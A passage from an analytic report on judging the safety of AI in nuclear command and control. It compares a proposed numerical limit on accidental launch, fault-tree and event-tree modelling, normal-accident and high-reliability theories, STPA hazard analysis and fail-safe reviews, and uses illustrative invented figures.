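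Saltini and Pan present the limit as a way to measure progress towards a broader goal, that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use. The two standards can conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state's present system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental launch each year and new software would halve it. The software would meet the goal, but the risk would still be 5,000 times the limit. A regulator who strictly enforced the limit would have to reject the improvement or shut down the whole command system. If instead the present chance were 1 in a billion and the software raised it to 1 in 100 million, the system would meet the limit but fail the goal.

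The limit must also specify whether it applies to each state or to all states combined. Saltini and Pan seem to want each state to meet it separately. If all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the limit, the yearly chance of an accidental launch by any of them would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

### The reactor precedent

The proposal follows the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. According to Saltini and Pan, regulators originally required several backup systems against the accidents they could foresee, without explicitly considering how likely any sequence of failures was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to change this by estimating the risks of accidents and radioactive releases. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which means listing accident sequences and calculating how often each should occur.

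After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, investigators recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research on the method. By 1986 the Commission's benchmark was that a large release of radioactive material should happen on average less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. It expanded the use of such estimates in regulation through a 1995 policy statement and later plans.

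Meanwhile, the industry pushed for performance-based rules, which set a result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. In the Commission's example, such a rule would require a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but would not specify a ripcord or an automatic device. The approach became more useful as companies proposed new kinds of reactor, because many safety features prescribed for older designs made no sense for them. Saltini and Pan expect AI to change even faster, so a list of required safeguards would soon be out of date.

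The analogy is weakest on measurement, because nobody can watch a command system for 10 million years the way they can watch a parachute open. A limit on accidental launch would be performance-based in form, but compliance would have to be calculated. Reactor regulators had the same difficulty with large releases, and Saltini and Pan note that the Commission has since refined its benchmark into standards that are easier to apply.

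Their suggested limit is ten times as strict as the 1986 benchmark. That may not be strict enough, because an accidental launch could start a nuclear war. They acknowledge that 1 in 10,000,000 might still be unacceptable.

### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts build a fault tree by putting the accident at the top, as the "top event", and asking what could have caused it directly. They join the causes with an AND gate if all of them have to happen, or with an OR gate if any one is enough. They repeat this for each cause until they reach failures whose probability they can estimate. Analysts multiply the probabilities at an AND gate if the causes are independent, and can add them at an OR gate if the probabilities are small.

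An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the branches as successes and failures of both safety systems and operators' actions. A fault tree can supply the chance that one safeguard in an event tree fails.

For example, suppose that an AI system reports missiles that do not exist and other sensors automatically check the report. All the numbers here are invented. The top event of the fault tree is that this check fails, which can happen in two ways:

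- No radar contradicts the report (a chance of 0.1) AND no second satellite contradicts it (0.07). Together these have a chance of 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007.
- OR the software that merges the readings has a fault and discards the contradiction (0.003).

The check therefore fails with a probability of about 0.007 + 0.003 = 0.01. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. One is the failure of both the radar and the second satellite, and the other is the failure of the merging software alone. A cut set with only one member deserves attention even if the probability estimates are unreliable, because no second failure is needed to cause the top event.

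### One invented attack a year

Saltini and Pan outline an event tree for this kind of error without giving numbers. In their tree, an AI system hallucinates threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may check them against the original early-warning readings. If both safeguards fail, someone formulates strike recommendations from the false data. The table adds a last safeguard, in which leaders reject the warning, and gives each step an invented probability.

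| Step | Chance that it fails | False warnings still uncorrected, per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports missiles that do not exist | – | 1 |
| Other sensors correct the report | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators catch the error | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Leaders reject the warning | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The result is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Three fairly ordinary safeguards, one of which fails once in a thousand times, seem enough to produce an extremely small number.

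However, the risk from this tree alone reaches the limit. Saltini and Pan would add up the risk from all initiating events, which could include hacked sensors, faulty communications and misread exercises. If there were ten equally dangerous kinds of event, each could contribute only 1 in 100,000,000. If the total exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove some uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

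### When safeguards fail together

The multiplication in the table is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. In general, the chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The second factor can be much larger than the ordinary failure rate of B. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

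Suppose that the operators check the report on a display that uses the same merging software as the automatic check. In the fault tree above, that software is responsible for 3 in 10 of the check's failures. If its fault always deceives the operators, and they miss other errors 1 per cent of the time, their chance of failing after the sensors have failed is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307,

or about 30 per cent. The yearly rate of accidental launch is then 1 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 in 1,000,000. This is thirty times the limit, although neither the sensors nor the leaders have become less reliable.

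An ordinary test of the operators might not reveal the problem. The sensor check would catch most false reports, and operators would handle those as well as before. Their failure rate across all false reports would rise only from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. To find the weakness, testers would have to look specifically at false reports that had passed the sensor check.

If the merging software caused only 1 in 100 of the sensor check's failures, the operators' chance of failing after the sensors would still double to 2 per cent, which would double the risk of launch. If leaders, too, relied on a summary from the same software and accepted the false warning one time in ten, the rate of accidental launch would be 1 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 1 in 3,300 a year.

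Safeguards that use AI can share a weakness in several ways. Two tools may have been trained on the same simulated attacks, or a contractor may have built both on the same model. Shanahan warns that using AI across nuclear command and beyond may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' understanding. This confidence is especially dangerous when several reports agree because one system produced them all. Giving operators a direct line to the radar crews might therefore reduce the risk more than making the AI somewhat more accurate.

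### A model built from real false alarms

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because it had mistaken a false alarm for an attack by the other. They call this inadvertent nuclear war, but it is accidental escalation by the definitions used here.

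The model follows the conference calls at NORAD and assumes that Russia has something similar. A signal from one sensor system leads to a missile display conference, in which officers investigate. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference. An alarm that still looks convincing goes to a missile attack conference, which includes the president. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, later reduced the core of this tree to one line:

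λ(launch) = λ(alarm) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

Here λ is a yearly rate, p₁ is the chance that an alarm reaches the second conference, p₂ is the chance that it goes on to the third, and p₃ is the chance that leaders then launch. The full model repeats the calculation for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorism that looks like a state's attack.

Some inputs came from records and others were close to guesses. These are the main ones.

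| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None in four years, two in each of three years | The same records |
| Launch after an attack conference in calm times | Anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 1 in 3 | One case, in 1995, without a launch |
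| Launch after an attack conference in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 1 in 2 | No cases |

The last two rows show how the researchers handled events that had never happened. They started by treating every probability of launch as equally likely and then updated on the record. After *n* alarms and no launches, the probability *p* has the distribution

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ,

whose average is 1/(n + 2). With only the Norwegian rocket of 1995 to count, *n* is 1 and the average is one third. This does not mean that Yeltsin had a one in three chance of launching. It is what the formula gives when there is almost no evidence.

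Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new inputs from these ranges each time. They considered two cases because leaders might dismiss any warning that came during a calm period.

| Yearly probability of mistaken launch | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Middle 90 per cent of results | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

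The first median, 0.009, is about 1 in 110 a year, or 90,000 times Saltini and Pan's suggested limit. Even the lowest figure in the table is 100 times the limit. If the model is even roughly right, the American and Russian systems exceeded the limit before anyone added modern AI to them.

These numbers probably don't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers think some of the inputs are too high, and a one in three chance of launch in calm times is hard to believe. But they also left out many possible failures, which would make the total too low. The alarm records were already thirty years old, and NORAD had stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. No mistaken launch occurred between 1975 and 2012, which counts against best estimates above about 0.08 a year but is only a loose check. The researchers advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

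The gap between the mean and the median would matter in any agreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark applies to the mean, which a few very dangerous possibilities can raise greatly. A government that reported the median instead of the mean in the first case would cut its apparent risk by more than half without changing its missiles.

### What the model is good for

The model is more useful for comparing policies, because an error that affects all the estimates equally would not change how the policies rank. When both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median in the first case fell from 0.009 to 0.003. When each country took its forces off high alert half of the time, without the other being able to tell, the median fell to 0.005.

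Submarines matter so much because of time. In a crisis, the model treats an alarm that officers have not explained before the time for a decision runs out as a possible attack. If they need *y* minutes on average to explain a false alarm, and leaders have *w* minutes before they must decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained is

e^(−w/y).

The researchers' most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. The table combines it with their most likely decision times for a crisis, when they assume that one kind of sensor is enough. The last column shows a hypothetical case added for this report, in which AI halves the time officers need.

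| Apparent attack | Decision time | Unexplained at 3.5 minutes | Unexplained at 1.75 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles towards the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Land-based missiles towards Russia | 16 minutes | 1% | 0.01% |
| Submarine missiles towards the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% | 16% |
| Submarine missiles towards Russia | Almost none | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

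Faster software would help enormously when officers already had time, but hardly at all when a submarine seemed to have fired from close to Russia, which is when moving the submarines farther away helps.

A crisis is also the most important common cause in the model. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and needed positive signs from any two for a high-confidence warning. Rising tension could supply one sign and a single faulty sensor the other, so the extra check was weaker in a crisis, when leaders were most likely to believe the worst. Blair also reported that in a crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as evidence of attack.

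The model accounts for this with separate calculations for calm periods and crises. Otherwise it mostly assumes its inputs are uncorrelated. That assumption was more reasonable for a satellite and a radar with separate software than it would be for two sensors that share a trained classifier.

### Adding AI to the tree

No published fault tree of nuclear launch appears to include a modern AI system. Barrett's 2016 follow-up for the research organisation RAND, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, used a similar model. More recent papers, such as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), apply the methods to AI in general. Another, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), includes the idea of a risk tolerance, a level of risk fixed in advance and compared with the estimates. The earlier *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a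 fault tree to study disasters caused by AI far more capable than people, and cites the 2013 nuclear model as a precedent.

The parts of a combined model exist, and AI could change nearly every term in the 2013 equation. Better classification would lower the rate of alarms, while hallucinations would raise it. Automation bias would increase the chance that officers pass an alarm to their superiors. A persuasive summary might make leaders more likely to launch, or a good one might give them a reason to wait.

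In the old model, halving the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk of war by less than half. The model uses past alarms to estimate how often officers dismiss them, so fewer alarms provide less evidence that they usually do. This effect comes from the statistical method and does not show that warning systems with few false alarms are dangerous. Anyone who builds a new model will have to watch for it, because it would make software that prevents false alarms look less useful than it is.

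### Routes that the limit does not cover

The model of 2018 shows how much of the danger falls outside accidental launch. Baum and colleagues set out to cover every important route to nuclear war and found 14. They divide them into two groups:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × p(threat) + λ(false) × p(false).

The first term covers six routes in which a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but faces another serious threat and strikes first. These routes begin with a crisis, a proxy war or a direct conventional war, and escalation may be intentional or not. The second term covers eight routes in which a state wrongly believes that another state has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or terrorism, and four with a false alarm. The false alarms come from military exercises, other real events such as the Norwegian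 rocket, human errors such as the 1979 test scenario, and technical faults such as the broken chip in 1980.

An AI system inventing threat data would count as a technical fault, which is one of the 14 routes. Baum and colleagues expected the risk from technical faults to decline over time if governments bought their equipment wisely, but early-warning software that hallucinates would be a good reason to doubt that.

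Other uses of AI could raise the first term without causing any accident. Software that reliably found an opponent's submarines might tempt either side to strike first, but it would pass a test for accidental launch if it produced no false alarms. It would therefore meet Saltini and Pan's numerical limit even though their broad goal would rule it out.

Baum and colleagues did not estimate the total probability of nuclear war, because they thought an estimate would require considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong. As a first step, they collected 60 historical incidents, including the bombings of 1945. Turning those into probabilities would require judging how close each one came to nuclear war, and historians disagree about that.

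Weapons that nobody could launch would meet any limit on accidental launches but would deter no one. The National Institute for Deterrence Studies, a think tank, approaches the subject from the side of deterrence in *AI in NC3*, a podcast episode about Saltini and Pan's proposal. The hosts discuss whether a risk model from civilian nuclear power can be applied to nuclear command, as well as AI's possible benefits for deterrence, its risks, and the human factors involved.

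Deterrence makes the comparison with reactors harder. An operator can shut down a reactor that may be unsafe and buy electricity elsewhere, but a government that depends on nuclear deterrence will not switch off its command system while engineers add another check. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, writes that quantified risk should arguably be central to decisions such as how alert to keep nuclear forces, because they trade one risk against another. A limit on accidental launch would address only one of those risks, so a state would also need to estimate how much a slower or more cautious system increased the chance of a deliberate attack.

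### If the number cannot be reached

Saltini and Pan accept several objections to their proposal. They acknowledge that regulators cannot always define a measurable result, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept some prescriptive rules. The commission has also kept defence in depth, which means layering safeguards that are highly unlikely to fail at the same time. Saltini and Pan want the same for nuclear command, with risk estimates showing where extra layers would help. This answers part of the common-cause problem, but only if someone checks that the layers are separate.

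They also concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, since the inputs are scarce and secret, or that the lowest achievable risk may still be too high. They argue that the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The reply is persuasive about the guarantee, but it goes too far in calling human control without such a limit "little more than an illusion of safety". In the invented example with independent safeguards, operators and leaders together reduce the rate of launch from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 10,000,000. Human control is valuable there, and the calculation shows how much of that value depends on people having their own information. Failing to find the number would show that nobody knows how safe the system is, not that it is unsafe.

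Secrecy would also make a numerical limit hard to verify, even though Saltini and Pan prefer broad safety goals partly to avoid the difficulty of verifying rules about software. To check another state's claim of 1 in 10,000,000, an inspector would need its fault trees, its failure records and the details of its safeguards. An enemy could use the same information to choose which safeguards to attack. Without inspection, each state would have to trust the other's calculation, much as it now has to trust the other's promise of human control.

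They suggest that the United States and China begin by agreeing on safety objectives and leading research into how to quantify these risks, including the limits of each technique. The research could start with more modest targets, such as a maximum rate, set by a command, at which operators fail to catch false warnings in exercises. The operator tests proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could help measure that rate. A command could find out within a few years whether it was missing the target, although the target would not establish the chance of nuclear war.

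Saltini and Pan write that probabilistic risk assessment captures human and organisational factors and safety culture poorly, and some accident theorists doubt that anyone can foresee all the ways a complex system's parts will interact. An analyst can give an operator's mistake a branch in the tree and a probability, but it is much harder to know where to put a commander who punishes officers for reporting faults, even though he could make every safeguard in the tree less reliable.

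## Examining the whole organisation rather than its components

Some safety researchers hold that many serious accidents come from interactions among parts that each work as designed, and they count rules, habits and incentives among the parts. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its landing legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated the signals as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The craft was then 40 metres above the surface, according to slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers. No study of component failure rates would have predicted the crash, because neither the legs nor the software failed.

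### Perrow's theory and Sagan's test

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the classic version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the accident at Three Mile Island. He described systems on two scales, interaction and coupling. Interactions are linear if they follow a sequence that operators expect and can see, and complex if parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily observe. Coupling is loose if the system has slack, such as time to stop and think, and tight if one step quickly forces the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department rarely causes another department to fail.

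Perrow argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow a central plan strictly. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

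American nuclear command seems to fit his description. It has more than 200 systems, and launch on warning leaves the president about six minutes to decide. A policy of riding out an attack would loosen the coupling without changing any of the machines.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on US nuclear forces against high-reliability theory, which holds that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology almost without accidents. Nuclear weapons looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory because commanders had strong reasons to put safety first, discipline was strict, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. Sagan studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber in Greenland in 1968, the alert during the Middle East war of 1973, and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. He found many close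 calls, some of them previously unknown, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the historical record better.

Several of the dangers came from safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba to watch for missiles. On 28 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, its operators were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a satellite rose over the horizon. They confused the two and wrongly reported that a missile was about to land near Tampa, Florida.

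In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 circling near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a safeguard. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a communication link had broken. In January 1968 a fire forced the crew to bail out, and the plane crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack. He found no sign that planners had considered this possibility.

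In a later article, Sagan explained why redundancy can backfire. Extra parts create extra interactions, one of which may disable several safeguards at once. People also check less carefully when they think someone else is checking, and leaders who feel well protected may take more risks. The broken chip of 1980 illustrates the first problem, since it corrupted test messages that NORAD sent continuously to check that its links were working.

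### The case for reliable organisations

High-reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they studied organisations such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggested they should. Carrier crews land planes on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are young and inexperienced.

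The researchers found that carriers could switch between centralised and decentralised authority. Officers ran routine work through a strict hierarchy, but when the deck got busy, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In one often-cited case, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

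If carriers can do this, Perrow's dilemma is less absolute than he thought. The nuclear record also looks better from this point of view. Officers who received false warnings checked them against other evidence, and after the 1979 alarm NORAD built a separate facility to avoid testing software on the live system. Leveson gives most of the credit to conservative engineering, noting that designers kept software out of the devices that prevent accidental detonation and relied on simple mechanical parts.

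The comparison with carriers is weaker when it comes to learning, because nuclear crews have less experience to learn from. A carrier crew lands planes every day and sees its mistakes at once, but nobody in nuclear command has ever handled a real attack. Nuclear crews have to learn from exercises and false alarms, and the records of these are mostly secret. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed such organisations could avoid accidents for ever.

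The same close call can support either theory. When officers dismiss an alarm in six minutes, the safeguards have worked, but the system has also produced the alarm. Sagan's cases show that a safeguard can create a danger its designers did not foresee, but they can't establish that a catastrophe is inevitable within any particular period. Perrow's theory doesn't give a rate of accidents either.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that research on military accidents has added little to this debate since Sagan. It examines the officials who buy military software and the contractors who write it. In its cases, their decisions made the people who later used the systems likely to fail. This matters for AI because a warning officer has no say over how a contractor trained a classifier.

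### Applying the theory to AI

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that even AI with a narrow purpose is prone to the kind of accident Perrow described. Such software is opaque, often part of a network, and deployed by companies and governments under competitive pressure, so errors can spread before anyone detects them. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reached a similar conclusion about military technology in general. It advised governments to expect accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects from systems that are complex, opaque, new and interactive.

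AI can change where a system falls on both of Perrow's scales. An opaque classifier adds complexity. Fast software tightens the coupling if commanders use the time it saves to act sooner, but loosens it if they use that time to check. The effect on safety therefore depends partly on orders and habits, which no test of the software would measure.

The Pentagon's plan to connect NC3 to its conventional command network suggests that the two systems will become more tightly coupled. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that AI is central to the "make sense" part of the strategy, in which software sorts and analyses incoming information. The plan is not evidence of which connections exist, but it is the kind of change that increases the risk of accidents according to Perrow's theory.

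### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares Perrow's concern about complexity but, unlike him, thinks engineers can find many dangerous interactions in advance. Her method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government department, directs something below it and receives feedback about the result. It also needs a model of what it controls, and an accident can follow when that model is wrong.

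The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges by making them register as spinning too slowly in the control system, which then sped them up until they wore out. The outcome would have been the same if a faulty sensor had caused the error, so Leveson analyses sabotage and malfunction together.

An analyst using STPA goes through five steps:

1. Name the losses that the system must prevent.
2. Name the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
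3. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what feedback each controller gets.
4. Take each control action in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. The possibilities are that the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon.
5. Find the scenarios that could produce each unsafe action, and change the design or the procedures to prevent them.

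### A tool that merges warning data

In a hypothetical example, a warning centre installs an AI tool that combines satellite and radar data and gives the duty officers a single warning of attack.

The losses to prevent are a nuclear launch against a country that has not attacked, and a real attack that leaders learn of too late to respond as they want. The corresponding hazards are that officers believe an attack is under way when there is none, or do not know about a real one.

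In the diagram, the sensors send data to the tool, the tool warns the officers, and the officers brief their commanders and the president. The officers also choose the tool's settings and can telephone the sensor sites. The contractor updates the tool, and a commander controls the officers through orders, training and discipline.

It is reasonable to treat a warning as a control action here because procedure requires officers to respond to it, even though it is strictly a report and not an order. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) made a similar choice when it studied automated information in nuclear power plants and modelled the flow of information, including the people and departments involved, as a control system. It also used a companion technique to examine an incident in which a plant's emergency diesel generator started unintentionally.

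| Unsafe action | When it is unsafe | One way it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Missiles are in flight | They follow an unusual path, and the tool filters them out as false tracks |
| A wrong warning | No missiles are in flight | One satellite's data arrive by two routes, and the tool counts them as two sensors that agree |
| A warning too early | Radars have not yet had a chance to detect anything | Officers assume that a merged warning means radar has confirmed the attack |
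| A warning too late | Missiles are in flight and time is short | The tool waits for data from a radar that is down for repair |
| A warning withdrawn too soon | Missiles are still in flight | The tool deletes any track that has no fresh data |

The early withdrawal shows how a danger can arise without any part failing. The satellites lose track of a missile when its motors burn out, three to five minutes after launch, and the radars may not pick it up until about the tenth minute. If the tool deletes every track that has gone two minutes without new data, it will cancel a true warning during this gap, even though the sensors and software all work as designed. An analyst who built a fault tree by listing parts that could break would miss this danger.

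The tool could keep tracks for longer, but a false warning caused by sunlight on clouds would then also stay on the screen longer. It might be better for the tool to keep the warning and show the age and source of every reading. Officers could then see that a lack of radar detections is evidence against an attack twelve minutes after a launch, but not after six.

The diagram also includes the commander who punishes officers for reporting faults. By doing so, he cuts off feedback to the contractor, who keeps believing that the tool works. An analyst can recommend a way of reporting faults that bypasses the commander without estimating how likely he is to punish officers.

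AI makes the fifth step harder because an analyst looking for scenarios has to ask how a controller represents the situation, which is hard to establish for a trained classifier. Engineers can specify what the classifier must never do and put checks around it, but they may not discover every input that would make it break the rule. In 2019, Leveson advised keeping AI out of NC3 altogether because nobody could justify enough trust in it. That advice rests on her judgement of AI, not on STPA, which can be used on systems with or without AI.

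### Published applications

No published analysis appears to apply STPA to nuclear command itself, although secret ones may exist. The closest is an assessment of American missile defence. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes this assessment using a fictional system. The Missile Defense Agency was combining radars, ships and interceptors that different programmes had developed separately. Each programme did its own safety work, but the agency also needed to know whether the combined system could launch an interceptor by mistake.

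The analysts filled in a worksheet for every control action. One was "fire enable", which lets a launch station accept orders to fire. The software was supposed to send it only if an operator had released the weapons and the system had at least one active track. However, operators chose the conditions under which an old track stopped counting as active. If they switched off all of these conditions, tracks would stay active indefinitely. An accidental weapons release could then enable live fire with no threat in the sky.

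A second scenario involved tests with a simulated interceptor. When a launch station switched from the simulator to real interceptors, the fire-control software registered the change only after a short delay, during which the software could send a test command to live weapons. Leveson adds a third scenario from the same work, in which a "fire enable" command and the later command cancelling it travel by different channels and arrive in the wrong order.

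These examples show that the method can find flaws that are easy to overlook, but not how much better it is than the alternatives, because the real findings are not public. Pereira and colleagues judge the assessment a success, but one of them was the agency's safety officer for the system and the other two worked for a safety engineering company. An accidental interceptor launch would also be far less serious than an accidental nuclear launch. Other researchers have used STPA on related problems. *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies it to ground-based missile systems, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Tools for Nuclear Materials Safeguards Evaluation* (Beauvais, Charlton and Williams) applies it to keeping track of nuclear material.

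### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can examine the whole organisation through a fail-safe review, an independent study of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems that looks for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists the kinds of safeguard involved, including coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon alone.

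The United States held its first such review in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the review with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. The defence authorisation act for 2022 required another review, an independent study of safety, security and reliability conducted in a similar manner to Kirkpatrick's. The Pentagon said it would cover the weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack.

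According to NTI, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. Very little else is public. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* lists the Kirkpatrick committee's final report but no report from 2024. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers examined AI or whether the government accepted their recommendations.

Such secrecy is normal. The Department of Defense (2014) summarised two reviews of its nuclear forces, whose teams had interviewed more than a thousand people. The internal review covered training, testing and command oversight and found systemic problems across the nuclear enterprise, but its full report remained classified. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), completed in June, examined whether the department could keep control of its nuclear forces after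 a nuclear attack. No version of it is public, even in redacted form.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews covering AI in every nuclear-armed state. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the appeal, argued that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews may have relied on: that systems behave largely as designed, human judgement remains central, and governments can adequately test the technology. She also wanted attention to AI outside nuclear command.

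A government can carry out a review without negotiating with anyone or revealing the results, which gives the proposal a practical advantage over a moratorium or a numerical limit. NTI has held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. It reports no completed review outside the United States.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. More than 30 years separated the two American reviews, but a contractor may update an AI system several times in one year. A review would need to set rules for the period before the next one, such as which software changes require a fresh analysis. STPA could help, since analysts can update the control diagram and re-examine the actions a change affects, as Pereira and colleagues did for missile defence.

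### Deciding what to fix first

Suppose a review finds 200 hazardous scenarios and the ministry has money to prevent 20. STPA does not estimate how likely each one is. Pereira and colleagues write that analysts can set priorities by asking which control actions do most to keep the system out of a hazardous state. That helps, but in the warning example it would rank both a wrong warning and an early withdrawal near the top and give no basis for choosing between them.

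The method also cannot determine when a system is safe enough, because no engineering method can decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI, and objects that AI companies and safety organisations have been deciding it for them. The analysis is complete when analysts have examined every control action in the diagram, but the system may still be too dangerous to use. Analysts will also miss scenarios if the diagram leaves out part of the system.

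Leveson would reply that the numbers used for ranking are often meaningless. Calculating a probability of failure requires failures to be random, and she argues that those of software and people are not. Software that mishandles a certain input will do so every time, and the uncertainty is whether that input will occur. A false ranking could then be worse than none, because it would direct money to the wrong hazards and persuade officials that they had dealt with the main ones. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Peter Hayes (2026) similarly argues that Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its procedures and weapons may give commanders false confidence in their ability to control nuclear operations under attack.

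This is a good argument against trusting precise figures, but a ministry must still choose which scenarios to prevent. If it prevents 20 out of 200, it has ranked them, and unless it gives its reasons, nobody can show that it chose badly. Leveson's claim about randomness is also too sweeping for some purposes. Testers can measure how often tired officers mistake a merged warning for radar confirmation, and the result would be useful even though people do not make mistakes at random.

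The civilian nuclear industry has begun to combine the two approaches. Clark (2019) reports that research for the electric power industry found no single method adequate for digital hazards, and that Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory, responded with a process based on both STPA and fault trees. NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, has proposed using STPA with probabilistic risk assessment to address systematic failures, including common-cause failures. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021), a study done with the US reactor regulator, also presents STPA as a way to find common causes that defeat supposedly different backups.

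A nuclear command could similarly use STPA to find the scenarios, measure the ones that exercises can reproduce, and rank the rest by judgement, with the reasons written down. The ranking would be rough, but reviewers could challenge it.

Neither method accounts well for an opponent. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, count nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems. A control diagram usually covers one of these systems, and its analysts can only guess at the others. If one state puts bombers on alert after a false warning, another may detect the preparations and raise its own alert. Both organisations could follow their procedures perfectly, and no controller would have the authority over both to stop the escalation.

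## Tracing escalation from outside nuclear command

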